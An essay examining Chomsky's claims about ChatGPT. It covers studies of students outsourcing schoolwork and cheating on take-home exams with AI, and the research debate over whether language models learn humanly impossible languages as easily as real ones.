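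Chomsky was roughly right about students who hand over the work and wrong about the larger group in the Middlebury trial, who asked for explanations. But "absolutely nothing" is too strong even for students who hand over the work. The six or so Middlebury students who left the writing to ChatGPT scored about 46 percent on the final test, against about 30 percent for the whole class before anyone had studied, though the two tests had different questions. These students also had a reading to look at and a small financial reason to remember it, so a student who pastes in a question the night before a deadline may well learn less. Still, reading over an essay before handing it in presumably teaches a little.

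"Avoid" is also partly the wrong word, because students may not know they are learning less. The Turkish students misjudged their progress, and the Middlebury students without AI guessed that using it would have raised their final scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. A student who believes this might use ChatGPT in order to learn.

### Is boredom to blame?

Chomsky blamed dull, test-driven schools. Schools in the Chinese county fit his description well, with classes of 50 to 60 students and a curriculum aimed at two entrance exams. About 80 percent of the county's students were using AI by June 2025. But the study did not include any less test-driven schools for comparison. It also found the largest losses among high-achieving students, who could just as plausibly be the most bored by school as the best suited to it.

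A case at Brown University is harder for him to explain. Roberto Serrano set a take-home exam for the first time in 34 years because some students were too traumatized by a mass shooting on campus to sit in a classroom. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that 40 of the 86 students in Serrano's advanced economics course scored 100. The average was 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier classes, even though the exam was harder than usual. Dozens of students gave the same convoluted argument for a problem with a simple proof, and ChatGPT produced that argument too when the graders gave it the problem.

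Serrano then announced that the final would be in person. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or skipped the exam, and Gioino reports that 22 of those who left had scored 100 on the midterm. The other 59 averaged about 48, and 19 of them failed.

TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* is too confident in inferring from the two sets of scores that only two students probably worked without AI. People do better at home with unlimited time, the final was a different exam, and some of these students had lived through a shooting a few months before. A drop in marks is weak evidence that any one student cheated, but the shared proof and the sharp fall in the average are hard to explain unless many of them did.

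Students' opportunity to cheat changed that semester, and boredom could explain the cheating only if Serrano had also become much duller. The class had also grown from its usual 30 or so, and Serrano suspected that many had enrolled because of the take-home exams. If so, they came for the grade, and livelier lectures might not have engaged them. Chomsky could reply that earlier students were just as bored but had no chance to cheat. That may be true, but then boredom doesn't explain when students cheat, and a school that removes the opportunity will do some good.

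Grades elsewhere are further evidence of this. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. In courses with a lot of writing and programming, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT came out, mostly where students did homework unsupervised.

Getting into a selective university doesn't seem to prevent cheating either, though Chomsky's confidence about MIT students might suggest that it does. Gioino reports that 47 percent of Harvard seniors in one survey admitted to cheating of some kind, and that Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to end 133 years of unsupervised exams. Neither fact is about MIT. A student can also love physics and still cheat in a required writing course, but Brown's students had chosen an advanced elective.

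Students' stated reasons for using AI don't single out boredom either. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that they often mention saving time, getting feedback, having help always available and getting support with writing. A student may want to save time because the work is dull, or because they have a job and four other courses. In the Middlebury trial, students with access to AI rated the task 11 percent more enjoyable than those without it, which suggests that AI can also make work a little less boring.

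None of these studies examined whether making classes more interesting reduces cheating, so Chomsky's remedy remains largely untested. The Middlebury trial hints at another remedy, giving students an immediate reason to know the material. Students there earned lottery tickets for correct answers on tests they had to take without help, and gained nothing by finishing early. Only 9 percent of the AI users left all the work to ChatGPT, compared with the 81 percent in China who seemed to be outsourcing their homework. The two groups differ in age, country and much else, but the incentive probably mattered.

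Serrano's remedy is close to the opposite of Chomsky's. From the next academic year, his weekly homework won't count toward the grade. He has also permanently dropped take-home exams, so supervised tests will decide who passes. Students will no longer be able to pass with a chatbot's answers, but they may still not do the homework themselves. In the Chinese county, where a single supervised exam decides who goes to college, most of the students who used AI still seem to have outsourced their homework to it.

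## How did the phrase enter the debate over what language models understand?

In the interview, Chomsky moved from schools to linguistics when he said that we learn no more about language from ChatGPT than from plagiarism. He based this claim on an argument about languages that nobody speaks.

### Languages no child could learn

If English speakers negated a sentence by making "not" the third word after the verb, "She reads old French novels" would become "She reads old French not novels". A programmer could write this rule in a line of code, but linguists know of no human language that works this way. Real grammars group words into phrases and clauses, and their rules refer to those groups. In "The woman who is waiting does not like novels", "not" follows "does" because "does" belongs to the main clause, even though "is" comes earlier. Chomsky argues that children are born expecting rules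 about phrases, so a child who heard only the counting version of English would not pick it up the way children normally learn a language, though an adult might work it out as a puzzle.

A system that learned rules based on phrases and rules based on counting equally well would not explain why human languages use only the first kind. Chomsky made this point by comparing such a system to a periodic table that includes impossible elements.

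The argument has two premises: people can acquire only some of the languages one could invent, and machines learn the rest just as easily. Since 2024, several research groups have tested the premise about machines.

### From the interview to an email

On February 27, 2023, two weeks after the Indian press reported the interview, Chomsky recorded a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen. In Conversations with Tyler's *Noam Chomsky on Language, Left Libertarianism, and Progress* (2023), Cowen asked him about the scientist Stephen Wolfram's suggestion that the models' success supports Chomsky's theory, because such limited methods could succeed only if language had an underlying structure for them to detect. Chomsky called this "partly true but partly misleading" and repeated the periodic-table comparison. He described how the models work in almost the same words as in the earlier interview,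 but he didn't call the result plagiarism.

On March 8, Chomsky used the word again in the New York Times, with a different meaning. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) accused the program of "plagiarism and apathy and obviation" but said nothing about students. Ian Roberts is a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull directs AI work at a technology company. Watumull had asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars so that people could live there. It listed arguments on both sides and, when pressed, replied that an AI has no personal perspective. The three men objected that it had summarized the standard arguments and refused to take a stand. Restating other people's arguments without credit can be plagiarism, but they mainly complained that ChatGPT had no view of its own, which is also true of a good encyclopedia entry.

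The essay also makes the argument about language, asserting that these programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Tristan Bove's Fortune report on the essay, *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’* (2023), appeared the same day. It quoted the line about plagiarism but left out the claim about impossible languages.

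That month, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent skeptic about current AI, defended the essay against its critics in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*. Chomsky emailed him moments after the post went up to say that "the high tech plagiarism works as well, or badly" for languages humans cannot acquire as for those they can. Chomsky was now using the phrase for the models themselves, rather than for students' use of them to write essays.

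Chomsky added that if the models got better at human language, this would only make their flaw clearer, because they would get better at impossible languages too. That follows if the improvement is general, and a larger model may well learn every kind of pattern better, including counting rules. But if engineers found a design that learned phrase-based rules more easily and counting rules less easily, its performance on human language would improve and the flaw would shrink. Chomsky ruled this out by calling the flaw a matter of principle, and he told Cowen that it "can't be modified", but he gave no proof in either place. His argument does mean that only a comparison between possible and impossible languages, and not a chatbot's fluency, can count against him.

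### What the critics were answering

The best-known replies to Chomsky from this period address the essay or his linguistics, not what he had told EduKitchen about students.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then doing work for OpenAI, compared refuting Chomsky to refuting people who had dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993. He followed this in *On overexcitable children* with a satire of people who refuse to be impressed. In it, farmers watch the Wright brothers circle a cornfield and explain that the machine only "seems-to-fly" and leaves the mystery of birds untouched. A commenter on the post pointed out that an airplane can be enormously useful and still be a poor guide to how birds fly, so Chomsky could accept the part about birds. In the same comment thread, Aaronson wrote that the deepest lesson of AI research is to give a machine a general rule for learning "basically anything"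 and a vast number of examples. This is close to Chomsky's description of the models, but the two men disagree about whether such a machine can teach us anything about people.

Aaronson thought it could, and had written that language models "massively illuminated at least one component of the human language faculty". Stephen Downes, a Canadian education technologist, quoted this line approvingly in his own post. He says at the start that he is responding to the New York Times article, though readers could easily think he is answering the interview because he writes about education. The article had predicted that a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Downes reported that ChatGPT handled this kind of task without trouble, and argued that nobody needs innate principles to learn a language. He also concluded that human learning doesn't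 involve working memory, but this goes beyond the evidence, because a machine's success shows only one way to learn and people may use another.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined the argument on a machine-learning mailing list. One of his former students had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, and it answered four. Hinton asked a young man with a learning disability the same question and got the same answer. He then asked the list whether anyone would conclude that the young man understood nothing. This is a fair reply to people who infer from a few silly mistakes that ChatGPT never understands anything, and the essay relies on such examples. Hinton's reply doesn't affect the argument about impossible languages, which would apply even to a model that made no mistakes.

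Marcus replied that correct answers don't reveal what is going on inside a system, just as a broken clock is right twice a day without any grasp of time. He pointed to Minerva, a Google model that could multiply two-digit numbers but failed with four-digit ones, as evidence that such systems match stored examples instead of understanding multiplication. That evidence is much weaker now that a model has discovered an algorithm no person had found. His general point about behavior is sound, but it gets harder to apply as models give correct answers more often. Marcus also admitted that the essay was overwritten, relied on anecdotes and engaged little with the empirical literature, though he still scored the contest "Chomsky 4, Challengers 0".

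The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the linguist Daniel Everett challenged Chomsky's life's work. Ramin Mirfakhraie (2023) put their objections to him in *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, an interview for Monthly Review Online that May. Piantadosi had argued in a paper that models produce humanlike language without being explicitly taught grammar, which suggests that biology determines less of language than Chomsky claimed. Everett had said that ChatGPT falsified the claim "that innate principles of language are necessary to learn a language".

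Chomsky answered that neither critic knew the research on how children acquire language. He said very young children master the basics of their language from sparse evidence (most words are rare, so a child hears few examples of each), while the models scan astronomical amounts of text. He called this the "minor" flaw, though he thought it alone made the comparison absurd. The "major" flaw was that the models do just as well with impossible languages.

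Everett is right if "necessary" means necessary for any learner, but Chomsky's claim is about children. Airplanes prove that flight doesn't require feathers, but not that birds could fly without them. The models' success still weakens Chomsky's case, because linguists can no longer argue that grammar is too intricate to learn from examples and must instead argue from how few examples a child gets.

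### Tests of the premise

Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that models learn impossible languages "with equal facility". They linked this claim to a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, according to *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025). The 2020 study used recurrent neural networks, an older design than ChatGPT's. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues found no other experiment on this point in the writings of Chomsky and his allies, and ran their own (*Mission: Impossible Language Models*, 2024).

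Kallini and colleagues took a collection of English text designed to resemble what a child hears and rewrote every sentence according to a rule. Some rules scrambled the words, some reversed all or part of the sentence, and some involved counting. In one counting language, the verb lost its ending and a marker for singular or plural appeared four words later, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In the comparison language, the marker came right after the verb. They then trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, from scratch five times on each language and measured its perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely words.

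GPT-2 did best on ordinary English and worst on randomly scrambled sentences. But reversed sentences were only a little harder than normal ones, and the counting languages differed minimally overall. In a closer test, GPT-2 predicted the marker better when it came right after the verb than when the model had to count, though it learned the counting rule too. Kallini and colleagues attributed the pattern to "information locality", meaning that GPT-2 learns more easily when words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

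Bowers and Mitchell argued that the hardest languages in the experiment would be hard for any learner. Random scrambling leaves no word order to learn, and the next hardest language scrambled sentences differently for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many random languages at once. In their view, the languages that matter are the ones GPT-2 learned almost as easily as English, and these support Chomsky. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), both Kallini's co-authors, replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every impossible language in the experiment was harder than English. They are right that "equal facility" was an overstatement, but Chomsky thinks that children can't acquire counting rules in the normal way at all, which is a much bigger difference than a small gap in perplexity.

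But the premise about people is less secure than it sounds. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Chomsky had allowed for this in his email to Marcus, saying that humans might learn such languages as puzzles, and his supporters cite evidence that the brain handles impossible languages in different regions from real ones. The decisive experiment would be to raise children on an impossible language, but Kallini and Potts (2025) observe in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that this would be deeply unethical.

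*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) explains a flaw that the linguist Tim Hunter found in the design itself. The counting language differs from its comparison language both in placing its marker by counting and in placing it farther from the verb. A fair test would compare the counting language with one whose marker is just as far from the verb but follows a phrase-based rule, such as "put it after the object". Without that comparison, the distance alone could explain GPT-2's difficulty.

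Later experiments tested more languages and got conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on twelve languages and found each one easier for the model than its scrambled or reversed versions, except Italian, where one scrambled version was about as easy. But the model didn't separate real languages in general from impossible ones, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for it than English with the words scrambled in groups of three.

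In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) compared how easily GPT-2 learned nine languages and six altered versions of each. It learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In seven of the nine languages, it did no better on the real version than on one that swapped the first and third words of every sentence. Ziv and colleagues used different text, a different way of splitting it into words and different training settings from the earlier studies, and they acknowledge that these choices could have affected the results. If so, GPT-2's advantage on real languages depends too much on such choices to support much of a theory about humans.

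Locality may also affect only how fast a model learns. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages by interleaving several independent sequences of symbols. With nine sequences, the previous eight symbols don't help predict the next one. GPT-2 took longer to learn these languages than ones with the same sequences laid end to end, and longer still as the number of sequences grew, but it always came within 1 percent of the best possible score. Chomsky also had a different bias in mind, one that concerns phrases rather than a preference for nearby words.

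All these experiments used small models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, which bears directly on Chomsky's claim that improvement would only expose the flaw. In one family of models, the 14-billion-parameter version had lower perplexity than the half-billion-parameter version on both real and altered English. The extra perplexity fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent for placing a marker four words after the verb, and from 5.5 to 2.9 percent for reversing part of the sentence. It grew only for random scrambling, from 33.6 to 39.3 percent.

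This is close to what Chomsky predicted. But Jia and colleagues started with models already trained on about 18 trillion words and word pieces, so they measured how well a system fluent in ordinary language adapts to altered English. A human adult might manage that too, by treating it as a puzzle. To test Chomsky's claim properly, someone would have to train large models from scratch on impossible languages. His public comments end in 2023, so he has not responded to these experiments or addressed later systems.

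Chomsky's premise therefore looks wrong for scrambled sentences and roughly right for counting rules and reversals. The counting rules matter more because his theory says a child can't acquire them. His conclusion that the models tell us "nothing" is harder to defend. Even a learner with few built-in expectations can show which features of language are learnable from text alone, which narrows down what a child would need to be born with. Kallini and Potts also propose changing the models, for example by weakening their near-perfect memory for long passages, to see whether they then learn more as people do, which would mean the flaw can be fixed.

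### Whether the plagiarism charge needs this argument

Chomsky's charge of plagiarism is separate from his claim about impossible languages. If he is right, humans learn only possible languages, yet they plagiarize all the time. A model could share every human bias about grammar and still reproduce a chapter of Harry Potter, and a model that mastered counting rules could still write something entirely new. Experiments on word order therefore can't show whether a model copies.

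In the interview, Chomsky used plagiarism partly as an analogy. A teacher who reads a copied essay, however good, learns nothing about how the student thinks, and Chomsky believed that a linguist who studies ChatGPT's sentences learns just as little about how people speak. The analogy would hold even if every sentence were original, as long as the program's way of producing them had nothing to do with ours. In his later email to Marcus, he used "high tech plagiarism" as an insult without the analogy, so a reader could easily think he was accusing the models of copying text, but his argument there was about what they can learn.
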